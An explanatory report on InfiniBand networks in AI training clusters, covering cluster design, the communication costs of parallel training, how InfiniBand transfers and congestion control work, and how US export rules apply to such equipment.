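# InfiniBand networking for AI training clusters and US export controls on it

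## Background: GPU clusters, their networks and export control

InfiniBand is a standard for high-speed computer networks. Builders of scientific supercomputers adopted it first, and companies that train large AI models now use it to connect thousands of processors so that they work, for practical purposes, as one machine. NVIDIA, the largest maker of those processors, has also been the dominant supplier of InfiniBand equipment since it bought the network company Mellanox in 2020. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI hardware to China under a growing set of rules, and people often describe InfiniBand as one of the restricted goods.

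### Inside a training cluster

A training cluster is built from GPUs, chips that each perform a very large number of simple calculations at once. Engineers also use the broader term "accelerator", which includes rival chips such as Google's TPU. Training a large model takes far more than one GPU. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su et al., 2026), a survey of the fast links between AI chips, estimates the minimum number needed to train Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Holding the parameters and the numbers that training keeps alongside them takes 102 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, and finishing the arithmetic in 60 days takes about 18,500. Meta reported using more than 16,000, which is close to the estimate.

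The larger figure comes from a division:

N = C / (ρ × F × T)

Here N is the number of GPUs, C is the total number of calculations in the training run, F is the peak speed of one GPU, T is the time available, and ρ is the fraction of peak speed that the GPUs sustain in practice. A slow network lowers ρ because GPUs waiting for data are not calculating, so the training run needs more GPUs or more time.

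Each server in a GPU cluster is called a node and typically holds eight GPUs. Inside an NVIDIA node, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own high-speed connection, through switch chips that let every GPU reach every other at full speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts NVLink's speed at 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for each H100 and 1,800 GB/s for each of the newer B200s. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) gives only 900 GB/s for the B200. The higher B200 figure probably adds both directions together, while the lower one counts a single direction. Mixing the two measures can throw off a comparison of network speeds by a factor of two.

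Nodes sit in racks, the tall cabinets that fill a data centre. Data normally leaves a node through an adapter, a card that connects a server or GPU to the network outside. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a current cluster in which each node has eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs and eight InfiniBand links, one per GPU, each running at 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Network engineers count in bits, while chip engineers use bytes, which are eight bits each. In bytes, each link runs at 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s), about a ninth of the B200's one-way NVLink speed. *DMuon-2* (2026) describes a nearly tenfold gap between NVLink and network speeds as typical of GPU clusters.

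A cable runs from the adapter to a switch, a box with many ports that forwards each packet of data towards its destination. Copper cables make connections within a rack or to the next rack, and optical fibre covers longer distances, up to 10 km according to the InfiniBand Trade Association's *InfiniBand™ Architecture Specification*. Builders commonly connect the first adapter of every node to one group of switches, the second adapter of every node to another group, and so on.

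No single switch has enough ports for thousands of adapters, so builders arrange switches in layers. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a Meta network for more than 100,000 GPUs. One layer of switches connects the GPUs within a rack, another connects the racks within a zone, a third connects the zones of a building, and further links join the buildings. Meta's network runs on Ethernet, but large InfiniBand networks have layers too. The higher layers usually have less capacity. Between zones, Meta's earlier network for Llama 3 had one unit of capacity for every seven that the GPUs below could in principle use, and the newer design has one for every 2.8. Each extra switch on the route also adds delay.

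The adapters, cables and switches together make up the fabric.

### Scale-up and scale-out

Engineers divide the connections in a cluster into two networks. The scale-up network joins GPUs within a node or rack over very fast links such as NVLink. The scale-out network joins nodes or racks to one another. InfiniBand is a scale-out technology, and the usual alternative is RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), which runs InfiniBand-style transfers on Ethernet equipment.

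A scale-up network connects a limited group of GPUs at very high speed, with a short, predictable delay. A scale-out network has to reach thousands of machines and keep a fault in one of them from spreading, and its speed between any two GPUs depends on the route and on other traffic. Xu and colleagues warn that the industry has not settled on its terms, and the boundary between the two kinds of network is moving. NVIDIA's scale-up networks have grown from 8 GPUs in a server to 72 in a rack, and *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* cites plans for 1,152.

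That growth changes how much traffic InfiniBand must carry. In the B300 cluster, any group of more than eight GPUs must send some traffic over InfiniBand, whereas in a 72-GPU rack, all 72 can communicate over NVLink. A country's ability to train large models therefore depends on both networks, and a shortage of equipment for one may matter less if the other is strong.

### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however small the message. To a first approximation, the time to deliver a message is the latency plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth.

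On a link with a bandwidth of 100 GB/s and a latency of 5 microseconds (millionths of a second), a 5 GB file, roughly a feature film, takes 50,000 microseconds to transmit, so the latency is negligible. A 100-kilobyte photograph takes 1 microsecond to transmit, but the latency brings the total to 6. Doubling the bandwidth would roughly halve the time for the film but only reduce the photograph's to 5.5 microseconds.

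Training produces both kinds of traffic, so a network's advertised speed in Gb/s is not enough to judge how good it is. Export rules tend to use that speed because regulators can read it off a data sheet.

### Where InfiniBand came from

InfiniBand is a published standard rather than a product. In August 1999 a group of computer companies founded the InfiniBand Trade Association to write it, merging two competing designs, one led by Intel and the other backed by Compaq, IBM and Hewlett-Packard. The founders intended InfiniBand to replace the connections inside servers, the Ethernet between them and the separate storage networks. That mostly did not happen. By 2002 Intel had given up its plan to ship InfiniBand chips, and Microsoft had gone back to Ethernet.

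InfiniBand found its market in supercomputers instead. In November 2003 a machine at Virginia Tech with 10 Gb/s InfiniBand ranked third in the world, according to the InfiniBand Trade Association's *Open, industry-standard RDMA specifications have ignited the era of AI*. By June 2024 InfiniBand connected 238 of the 500 systems on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers, and RoCE connected 121. Scientific simulation and AI training both split one job across many machines that must keep exchanging results, so AI companies could adopt a network that supercomputer builders had already tested. Link speeds have since risen from 10 Gb/s to 800 Gb/s.

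InfiniBand attracted both groups because it offers low delay with little work for the processor. It achieves this through remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer read or write another's memory without involving its operating system. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes InfiniBand as a dedicated fabric with its own adapters, links and switches. The InfiniBand Trade Association also wrote the RoCE standard, so it maintains both InfiniBand and its main competitor. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA sit on the association's steering committee, according to its *About the InfiniBand® Trade Association*.

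US export law classifies individual products rather than standards such as InfiniBand, so an InfiniBand adapter, an InfiniBand switch and the cable between them may well have separate classifications.

### How US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most American export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The opening part of the regulations, *General Information*, includes purely civilian goods in their scope, so an ordinary American office chair is "subject to the EAR". It also notes that only a relatively small percentage of the exports they cover need a licence application. Knowing that a piece of equipment is subject to the EAR is therefore not enough to establish whether a given shipment needs a licence.

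A licence is permission from BIS for a transaction that would otherwise be illegal. The exporter applies, and BIS approves or refuses. A licence requirement is therefore formally weaker than a ban, but it has the same effect if BIS refuses every application.

Exporters start by classifying an item to find out whether they need a licence, and they may do this themselves. Each entry in BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains the code with the example 3A001. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment, and the remaining digits show why the United States controls the item (national security, in this case) and distinguish one entry from another. Computers fall in category 4 and telecommunications in category 5. A network that connects many computers so that they work as one could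 plausibly belong in either, and eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* requires exporters to check computer equipment with networking functions against the telecommunications entries as well. Anything subject to the EAR that matches no entry goes into a residual class called EAR99.

The exporter then looks up the destination on a chart of countries and reasons for control. An X where the country's row meets the column for a reason that applies to the item means that the shipment needs a licence, unless an exception applies. In a hypothetical example from BIS, an item worth $10,000 that is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons is going to Chad. The chart has an X for Chad under the relevant national security column and none under anti-terrorism, but one X is enough to require a licence. The exception for low-value shipments doesn't apply because its limit for this item is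 $5,000, so the exporter checks whether another exception does.

These controls apply to items, and depend on the goods' technical characteristics and destination country. BIS also controls buyers. Its Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence, sometimes even for goods that would otherwise not need one (BIS, 2020). End-use controls depend on what someone will do with the goods. In May 2025, BIS warned in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that supplying hardware for training AI models may require a licence, because the models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The warning covers advanced chips and also "commodities subject to the EAR", a phrase broad enough to include network switches.

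Controls on buyers and uses cover many more products than controls on items. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* says they apply to everything subject to the regulations, including EAR99 goods, unless BIS specifies otherwise, and that licence exceptions generally do not apply. A switch can therefore need a licence for a particular Chinese company even if it does not need one for China in general.

The regulations also apply outside the United States. They cover re-exports of US products from one foreign country to another, foreign products with more than a set share of controlled US content and, under the foreign direct product rule, certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

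BIS often combines these tools. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (delivery to a buyer or country that no licence covers). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting conditions. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world if they are bound for data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), this end-use control also covers equipment that contains advanced chips.

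### Is InfiniBand export-controlled?

The common description of InfiniBand as export-controlled has some basis. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of US chip controls, says the stated goal of those controls is to limit China's ability to network GPUs into a supercomputer. The Commerce Control List has an entry for equipment that links computers at more than 2.0 GB/s per link, and an 800 Gb/s InfiniBand link runs at 100 GB/s, fifty times that threshold. But a note to the entry exempts several kinds of network hardware, so whether the entry covers InfiniBand depends largely on how broad the exemption is.

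Other evidence points the opposite way. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives examples of controlled items that an AI data centre needs: "supercomputers", advanced chips and anything containing them, certain high-bandwidth memory and certain servers. Switches, adapters and cables are not among the examples. And *Whack-a-Chip* reports that the Chinese company Tencent published a training script for its Hunyuan-Large model that turned on RDMA over InfiniBand between eight-GPU nodes. (The script is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same software settings also turn on RoCE.)

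It is unclear how much even a complete ban on InfiniBand sales would achieve, because Ethernet also connects very large clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a broader limit, in which treaty partners would arrange AI chips in small groups with very slow links between them. The limit would apply to every connection out of a group, whichever standard it follows. Large training runs would still be possible, but they might take 100 times as long. US export rules instead cover particular goods, buyers and uses. What do those rules control when someone ships InfiniBand equipment, and do they limit how large a training cluster a country such as China can build?

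## Why training needs a fast network

Training repeats a short cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. Each step starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text, often a few million tokens (words or fragments of words), and predicts each next token. A backward pass then calculates the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the prediction error. The training software uses the gradients to adjust the parameters before the next step. When many GPUs share the job, each one processes only part of the batch or holds only part of the model, so they must exchange data in every step. A delay of half a second per step can add days to a training run.

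### Four ways to split the work

Data parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a complete copy of the model and a different portion of the batch. Each copy produces different gradients, so the GPUs must combine them to keep the copies identical. They do this with an all-reduce, in which every GPU contributes its gradients and receives the total. An all-reduce is a collective operation, meaning a communication step in which many GPUs take part. In data parallelism, it moves a great deal of data, but only once per step.

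Many models are too big for a single GPU, so engineers have to divide the model as well as the batch. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic in every layer across several GPUs, which then add up their partial results in an operation called an all-reduce. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, count four all-reduces per layer in each pass through the model and back. The GPUs typically cannot do other calculations while they wait for an all-reduce to finish.

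Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. Each GPU sends its output, a modest amount of data, only to the next GPU. Idle time is a bigger problem than data transfer, because the last GPU has nothing to do until the first results reach it. To shorten the wait, the software splits the batch into micro-batches and feeds them in one after another. With p stages and m micro-batches, GPUs are idle for about (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the step, or 18% with eight stages and 32 micro-batches.

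Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, according to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). The experts are on different GPUs, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back. Each trip is an all-to-all, a collective operation in which every GPU sends different data to every other GPU. Each expert layer needs two all-to-alls in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

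Large training runs combine several of these methods. *NIXT* (2026) analyses a run of NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B on 2,048 GPUs, with 8-way tensor parallelism and eight pipeline stages, which leaves 32 copies of the model. Network adapters carried 70.4% of the bytes in the run's collective operations, and NVLink carried nearly all the rest. Li and colleagues found that tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of the traffic in their runs, and engineers usually keep that traffic inside a node. Li's team mostly trained only two copies of a model, which may explain part of the difference. The load on a network such as InfiniBand depends heavily on how engineers split the model.

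### The cost of an all-reduce

A common way to perform an all-reduce is to arrange the GPUs in a ring, where each sends data only to the next. Suppose N GPUs each hold S bytes of gradients and divide them into N equal chunks.

In the first phase, called a reduce-scatter, each GPU sends one chunk to its neighbour. The neighbour adds its own numbers for that chunk and sends the sum onward in the next round. After N − 1 rounds, each GPU holds one chunk that includes every GPU's contribution. In the second phase, called an all-gather, the finished chunks travel around the ring until every GPU has all of them, which takes another N − 1 rounds. A GPU sends S/N bytes in each round, so in total it sends:

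2(N − 1) × S/N = 2(N − 1)/N × S

With four GPUs, each sends 1.5 times the size of its gradients. With 128 it sends 1.98 times, and the multiple never reaches 2. A bigger ring therefore barely increases the load on each link, which is why the method works for large clusters. But it doesn't reduce the load either. (Some InfiniBand switches can do the adding themselves, which roughly halves what each GPU has to send.)

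### A worked example

A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of gradients at 16 bits each. If it trains on 1,024 GPUs with 8-way tensor parallelism, eight GPUs share each copy of the model, so there are 128 copies and each GPU holds 17.5 GB of gradients. Each GPU performs an all-reduce with its counterparts in the other 127 copies and sends about 35 GB. That takes 0.7 seconds on a 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) link and 11.2 seconds on a 25 Gb/s link.

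The calculations take about six operations per parameter per token, so a step of 4 million tokens requires 6 × 70 billion × 4 million, or about 1.7 × 10^18 operations. If each GPU achieves 400 teraflops (400 trillion operations per second), about 40% of an H100's peak, the cluster needs 4.1 seconds for the calculations. If the GPUs finish calculating before they start to communicate, a step takes 4.8 seconds on the fast network and 15.3 seconds on the slow one. Communication takes up 15% of the step on the fast network and 73% on the slow one.

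Training software avoids much of this loss by exchanging gradients during the backward pass. This pass works from the last layer to the first, so GPUs can start exchanging the last layer's gradients while they are still calculating the others. The backward pass is about two thirds of the arithmetic, or 2.7 seconds here, and in the ideal case any exchange shorter than that adds no training time.

| Link speed per GPU | Gradient exchange | Step without overlap | Step with ideal overlap |
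| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 Gb/s | 0.7 s | 4.8 s | 4.1 s |
| 100 Gb/s | 2.8 s | 6.9 s | 4.2 s |
| 25 Gb/s | 11.2 s | 15.3 s | 12.6 s |

With ideal overlap, a 100 Gb/s network is almost as good as a 400 Gb/s one for this job, while a 25 Gb/s network makes each step three times as long. Real overlap is less complete, because the first layer's gradients come last, when no calculation is left to overlap with their exchange. Communication can also compete with calculation for the GPU's processors and memory. *Chopper* (2025) found that the few GPUs with almost no overlap finished one backward-pass calculation in 15–20% less time than the median GPU.

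The spare capacity shrinks as the cluster grows. With 4,096 GPUs and the same batch, the backward pass takes only 0.7 seconds, but each GPU still has to send 35 GB, so even 400 Gb/s is only just enough. On the 25 Gb/s network, quadrupling the number of GPUs would shorten the step only from 12.6 to 11.5 seconds. Extra GPUs therefore can't make up for a slow network unless the batch grows too. Li and colleagues note that engineers typically fix the batch size for a given model, because too large a batch can harm the result. Another option is to synchronise the copies less often, as low-communication training does.

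Tensor parallelism requires far more communication. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers. Each copy processes about 31,000 tokens per step, so every all-reduce covers about 0.5 GB, and each of the eight GPUs sends about 0.9 GB. With four all-reduces in each of the 80 layers, each GPU sends nearly 290 GB per step, eight times the gradient traffic. An H100's NVLink, at 450 GB/s in each direction, can carry that in 0.6 seconds. A 400 Gb/s network link would need 5.7 seconds, and the GPUs could do little else in the meantime, so even a very good InfiniBand network cannot replace NVLink for this traffic. *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang et al., 2025) reports that extending tensor parallelism across nodes has pushed communication above 50% of training time in some cases.

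Li and colleagues measured the same imbalance. In their runs of dense models (those without experts), tensor parallelism took 10–45% of step time and data parallelism only about 1%. They expect data parallelism's share to stay at about 1% in larger clusters. That seems right if each copy of the model keeps the same amount of text to process. If the total batch is fixed, however, each copy gets less text as the cluster grows, so steps get shorter and the gradient exchange takes a larger share of each one. Their runs also somewhat understated the traffic data parallelism can create. With only two copies, the ring formula gives half the traffic per GPU that it gives with many, and pipeline stages left each GPU with fewer gradients to send.

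### When latency matters more than bandwidth

Each round of the ring also adds the latency of one hop. The 128 copies in the example need 254 rounds, which at 5 microseconds each add 1.3 milliseconds, negligible beside 0.7 seconds. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs split the same way would have 12,500 copies and need about 25,000 rounds, adding 0.12 seconds even if each hop still took only 5 microseconds.

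In practice, some hops take longer than others. In Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs, latency compared with that within a rack is 7 times as high between racks in the same zone, 15 times as high between zones, and 30 times as high between buildings, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*. Meta's engineers responded by adopting older supercomputing methods for some collective operations. One of these, recursive doubling, doubles the data each GPU holds with every round, so an all-gather among 128 GPUs takes 7 rounds instead of 127.

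Latency slows small messages the most. Li and colleagues found that a transfer between two GPUs in one of their NVSwitch nodes had to reach 128 MB before it used the full bandwidth. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training the Swiss model Apertus on a supercomputer. Engineers profiled the system and found many small collective operations in the phases with the most communication. After they combined these operations and tuned other parts of the system, the 70-billion-parameter version reached about 80% strong-scaling efficiency on 4,096 GPUs, or about 80% of the speed-up that perfect scaling would give.

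All-to-all exchanges between experts produce smaller messages than an all-reduce because each GPU divides its data among many recipients. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) simulated DeepSeek-V3's training with each all-to-all carrying 231 MB among 64 GPUs, or at most about 4 MB for each recipient. The next calculation usually can't start until the last message arrives. However, latency-bound operations don't always add much to training time. The same simulation included hundreds of 32-kilobyte exchanges, which are latency-bound because their data would take under a microsecond to transmit at 400 Gb/s, and they accounted for only 0.14% of training time.

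When GPUs exchange data in a ring, one slow link slows them all, because every chunk passes through every GPU. Ferrero and colleagues tested this on two nodes with four H200 GPUs each. Halving the bandwidth between one pair of GPUs cut the speed of an all-gather across all eight from 74 to 45 GB/s. Their software detected the fault, rerouted the traffic within 78 milliseconds and raised the speed to 60 GB/s. They also simulated much larger clusters in which one GPU's link dropped from 400 to 50 Gb/s. Without rerouting, training took up to 2.85 times as long for Llama 3.1 405B and up to 4.99 times as long for DeepSeek-V3.

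Such faults are common in large clusters. Ferrero and colleagues cite an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour, even if each link between an adapter and a switch failed only once in five years on average. Partial faults are harder to spot than complete ones, and those caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average.

The placement of a job's GPUs in the network affects how fast they communicate, even when nothing is broken. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025), which covers training with more than 9,600 GPUs, found that spreading a job over more blocks of the network slowed collective operations by up to 17% and direct transfers between GPUs by up to 70%.

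### How much GPU time communication takes

The share of training time spent on communication varies widely between real jobs. Li and colleagues obtained records from a partner company for five models training on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took up to 20% of step time for the least affected model and up to 55% for the most affected. The company did not let them name the models, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference.

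In mixture-of-experts models, the share of training time spent on communication depends mainly on how many nodes the experts are spread over. *Expert Coupling in MoE Pretraining* (2026) measured a 12-layer model with 128 experts per layer. When each token used two experts, all-to-all exchanges took 13.5% of step time with the experts on one 8-GPU node and 44.8% with the experts spread over four nodes. When each token used six, the share rose from 24.0% to 60.4%. These figures include time that GPUs spent waiting for one another, so a faster network would save only part of the exchange time. *DisagMoE* (2026) found a similar rise, from 22% on one node to nearly 78% on eight.

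Companies that train such models try to avoid spreading experts so widely. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, published MegaScale, a system for training on more than 10,000 GPUs. Jin and colleagues describe its successor for mixture-of-experts models, which keeps the exchange between experts inside each node and uses pipeline parallelism between nodes. Before the redesign, communication took 32% of training time for one of ByteDance's internal models on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. With the redesign, a model with 352 billion parameters trained up to 1.88 times as efficiently on 1,440 GPUs as it did with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used training software. Better overlap of communication and computation, less traffic and faster GPU code all contributed. DeepSeek also adapted its training to GPUs with slower links.

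Software can matter as much as hardware for dense models too. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) compared training methods on several machines. Plain data parallelism often spent more than 70% of its time on communication at larger scales, while a variant called fully sharded data parallelism stayed below 10%. In this variant, each GPU stores only a fraction of the parameters and fetches the rest of each layer's parameters while it is still calculating the previous layer. At Meta, better communication software alone shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%.

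As a rough estimate, if communication takes 32% of training time and none of it overlaps with calculation, halving the network's bandwidth makes training 32% longer. Cutting the bandwidth to a sixteenth, from 400 to 25 Gb/s, makes training take almost six times as long. Both figures are probably too high for a real cluster, because some of the communication runs over NVLink and engineers would redesign the training to suit the network. Still, they suggest that a moderately slower network is a nuisance, while a drastically slower one could make a large run impractical.

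### How large is a large training run?

A common benchmark for a very large training run is 10^26 operations. At 400 teraflops per GPU, that takes 2.5 × 10^11 GPU-seconds, or 2.9 million GPU-days. The 1,024 GPUs in the worked example would need nearly eight years. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 GPUs.

Newer chips reduce the number of GPUs needed. NVIDIA achieved 1,048 teraflops per GPU when training DeepSeek-V3 on its GB200 system. At that rate, about 12,000 GPUs would be enough. Those are benchmark results, and a run of several months would lose some time to faults and restarts.

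*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions. Anthropic's largest models may have used more, and the totals presumably leave out the experiments that precede a final run.

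Anthropic now recommends regulating large developers' models that are trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold it previously supported, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A training run of that size needs about 3,200 GPUs for 90 days at 400 teraflops each, or 1,200 at the GB200 rate. A "large" run can therefore use anywhere from about a thousand GPUs to tens of thousands, depending on the chip and the model.

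All of these clusters are small compared with the world's stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates is equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Even 32,000 H100s would be less than 0.2% of that. But the chips in a cluster have to work together, and if a slow network tripled the length of each step, as the 25 Gb/s links did in the worked example, a 90-day run would take nine months.

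## How InfiniBand works

InfiniBand uses RDMA to shift most of the work of moving data from each node's main processor to its network adapter. On an ordinary network, a program passes its data to the operating system, which copies it, divides it into packets and sends them to the network card. The receiving computer reverses these steps. At 400 Gb/s, this work could take up much of a server's processing power.

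### One transfer, step by step

In the 70-billion-parameter example, 128 GPUs form a ring and pass gradients along in chunks of about 137 megabytes. Suppose GPU A has to send one chunk to GPU B, which is in another node.

Before training starts, software on each node registers a region of GPU memory with the adapter and gets a key that permits access to that region. Each node also creates a queue pair, made up of a send queue for outgoing work and a receive queue for incoming messages. The nodes then exchange their queue pair numbers, memory addresses and keys. The operating system helps with this setup but takes no part in the transfers that follow.

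To send the chunk, software on A's node adds a request to the send queue. The request contains the data's location and length, its destination address in B's memory, and B's key. A's adapter then reads the data directly from the GPU's memory, a feature NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. Without it, each node would have to make an extra copy of the data in its main memory. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft cluster that uses this feature and gives every GPU its own 800 Gb/s adapter, so GPUs in the same node don't compete for a link.

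The adapter cuts the chunk into about 33,000 packets of up to 4 kilobytes (KB) each. Every packet carries a destination address, the number of B's queue pair and a sequence number. The adapter spreads the bits over parallel lanes, usually four. According to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cables Primer Overview*, each lane takes four wires in a copper cable or two fibres in an optical one.

At the other end of the cable, a switch reads the packet's destination address, finds the matching output port in a table and forwards the packet. In a large cluster, a packet may cross three or five switches.

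B's adapter checks the packets for errors and gaps, checks the key and writes the data directly into B's memory. It also sends acknowledgements, and A's adapter resends any missing packets. Once B's adapter has acknowledged everything, A's adapter puts an entry in a completion queue, where A's software can see that the transfer has finished. B's processor is not involved in the transfer, so A typically sends a small signal afterwards to show that the data is ready to use. At 400 Gb/s, the whole chunk takes about 2.7 milliseconds.

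This kind of transfer is an RDMA write. In an RDMA read, the adapter fetches data from the other node's memory instead. InfiniBand also supports ordinary messages, for which the receiver decides in advance where incoming data should go.

RoCE adapters do all of this in much the same way over Ethernet. InfiniBand differs from RoCE mostly in the network between the adapters.

### Credits instead of dropped packets

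Each switch port has a limited amount of memory, called a buffer, for packets waiting to leave. If packets arrive faster than they leave, the buffer fills, and a conventional Ethernet switch discards whatever doesn't fit.

InfiniBand uses credits to avoid losing packets to congestion. On each cable, the receiving device grants credits for its free buffer space, and the sending device can send only as much data as its credits cover. GSI's *InfiniBand*, a technical guide from a German physics laboratory, gives the unit as 64 bytes, so a 4 KB packet uses at least 64 credits. The receiver grants more credits as it forwards packets and frees space. Every cable along the route works this way, so congestion normally delays packets rather than destroying them. Damaged packets still need to be retransmitted.

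A receiver needs enough buffer space to keep the sender transmitting until new credits arrive. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre of fibre, so a round trip over a 100-metre cable takes about 1 microsecond. An 800 Gb/s link sends 100 KB in that time, so the receiver needs at least that much buffer space. For a 10 km cable, it needs at least 10 MB. This is probably one reason long InfiniBand links need special equipment, such as the MetroX-3 XC, which NVIDIA sells for distances of up to 40 km.

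Credits can also spread congestion, which is a serious drawback. If eight GPUs send to one GPU at once and all the links run at 400 Gb/s, each sender can average only 50 Gb/s. The last switch's buffer fills, so it stops granting credits to the switches before it, and their buffers fill in turn. This can delay packets that are going elsewhere but share a cable with the blocked traffic. *Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects* (Piarulli, Faltelli et al., 2026) calls these delayed transfers "victim" flows.

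InfiniBand has two defences against this. Each cable can carry several virtual lanes with separate credits, so a blockage in one lane doesn't have to stop the others. Congested switches can also mark packets, which prompts the receiving adapter to notify the source to slow down. Piarulli and colleagues warn that performance depends heavily on how engineers tune this mechanism, including how full a buffer must be before marking starts and how quickly senders speed up again.

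Bonato and colleagues quote measurements from Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with 200 Gb/s InfiniBand links, where latency ranged from 1.9 to 132 microseconds and bandwidth from 210 to 395 Gb/s. They also modelled how occasional delays would affect training Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, on 4,096 GPUs. When 1% of messages took 250 microseconds instead of 5, training slowed by no more than 1%. It slowed by 5% when 10% of messages were delayed, and by more than 24% when half were. Occasional delays therefore seem tolerable, but their modelling leaves out bursts of congestion that hit many messages at once, which could slow training more.

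### The subnet manager and adaptive routing

In an InfiniBand network, a program called the subnet manager controls routing centrally. It finds every adapter, switch and cable, gives each device an address, calculates the routes and loads a forwarding table into every switch. If a cable fails, it calculates new routes. Ethernet switches, by contrast, commonly work out routes by exchanging information with one another.

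Because the subnet manager has a map of the whole network, it can spread routes evenly across the cables and avoid routes that form a loop. In a loop, every switch could have a full buffer while waiting for credits from the next, and traffic would stop.

The subnet manager can run on a switch or on a separate server. NVIDIA's *QM97XX 1U NDR 400Gbps InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual* rates the one built into its 400 Gb/s switches for up to 2,000 nodes. Operators of bigger networks can use Unified Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's separate management software.

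InfiniBand's 16-bit addresses also limit the size of a subnet. There are 65,536 possible addresses, of which, according to GSI's guide, about 48,000 are for individual devices and the rest are for groups of devices. Switches need addresses too, so a network with more than about 48,000 adapters and switches in total must be split into several subnets connected by routers. NVIDIA's manual for its 800 Gb/s switches lists routing as an optional feature.

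With fixed routes, a switch sends all packets for one destination through the same port. Training traffic tends to consist of a few very large transfers, so two of them can share a cable, each at half speed, while the cable beside it is idle. Adaptive routing reduces this problem. The subnet manager gives each switch a group of ports that lead equally well to the destination, and the switch chooses among them based on how busy they are. The receiving adapter then has to handle packets that may arrive out of order.

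Adaptive routing works well for congestion in the middle of the network, where alternative routes exist. It can't help when eight GPUs all send data to the same GPU, because every route ends at the same cable. Piarulli and colleagues point out that the senders then have to slow down.

### Adding up gradients inside the switches

In an all-reduce, the GPUs normally do the adding, and the network only carries the data. NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches can do the adding themselves, using SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol).

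SHARP arranges the switches as a tree. Each GPU sends its gradients once, to the nearest switch, which adds up everything it receives and forwards a single result to the switch above. The switch at the top calculates the total and sends it down, and the switches below copy it to every GPU.

Graham, Levi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP) Streaming-Aggregation Hardware Design and Evaluation*, tested SHARP on 64 servers, with 16 connected to each of four lower switches and one switch above those. If each server has 1 GB of numbers to add, the traffic in a network of that shape is as follows:

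| Data sent | Ring, neighbours mostly on the same switch | Ring, neighbours always on different switches | SHARP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By each server | 1.97 GB | 1.97 GB | 1 GB |
| By all 64 servers | 126 GB | 126 GB | 64 GB |
| From the lower switches to the upper one | 7.9 GB | 126 GB | 4 GB |

The ring figures come from the formula 2(N − 1)/N × S, with N = 64 and S = 1 GB. In a well-ordered ring, only four of the 64 connections between neighbours pass through the upper switch, compared with all 64 in a badly ordered one. With SHARP, each lower switch turns 16 GB of incoming data into 1 GB, so the order of the servers doesn't matter. SHARP also replaces the ring's 126 rounds with one trip up the tree and one back down, which reduces latency.

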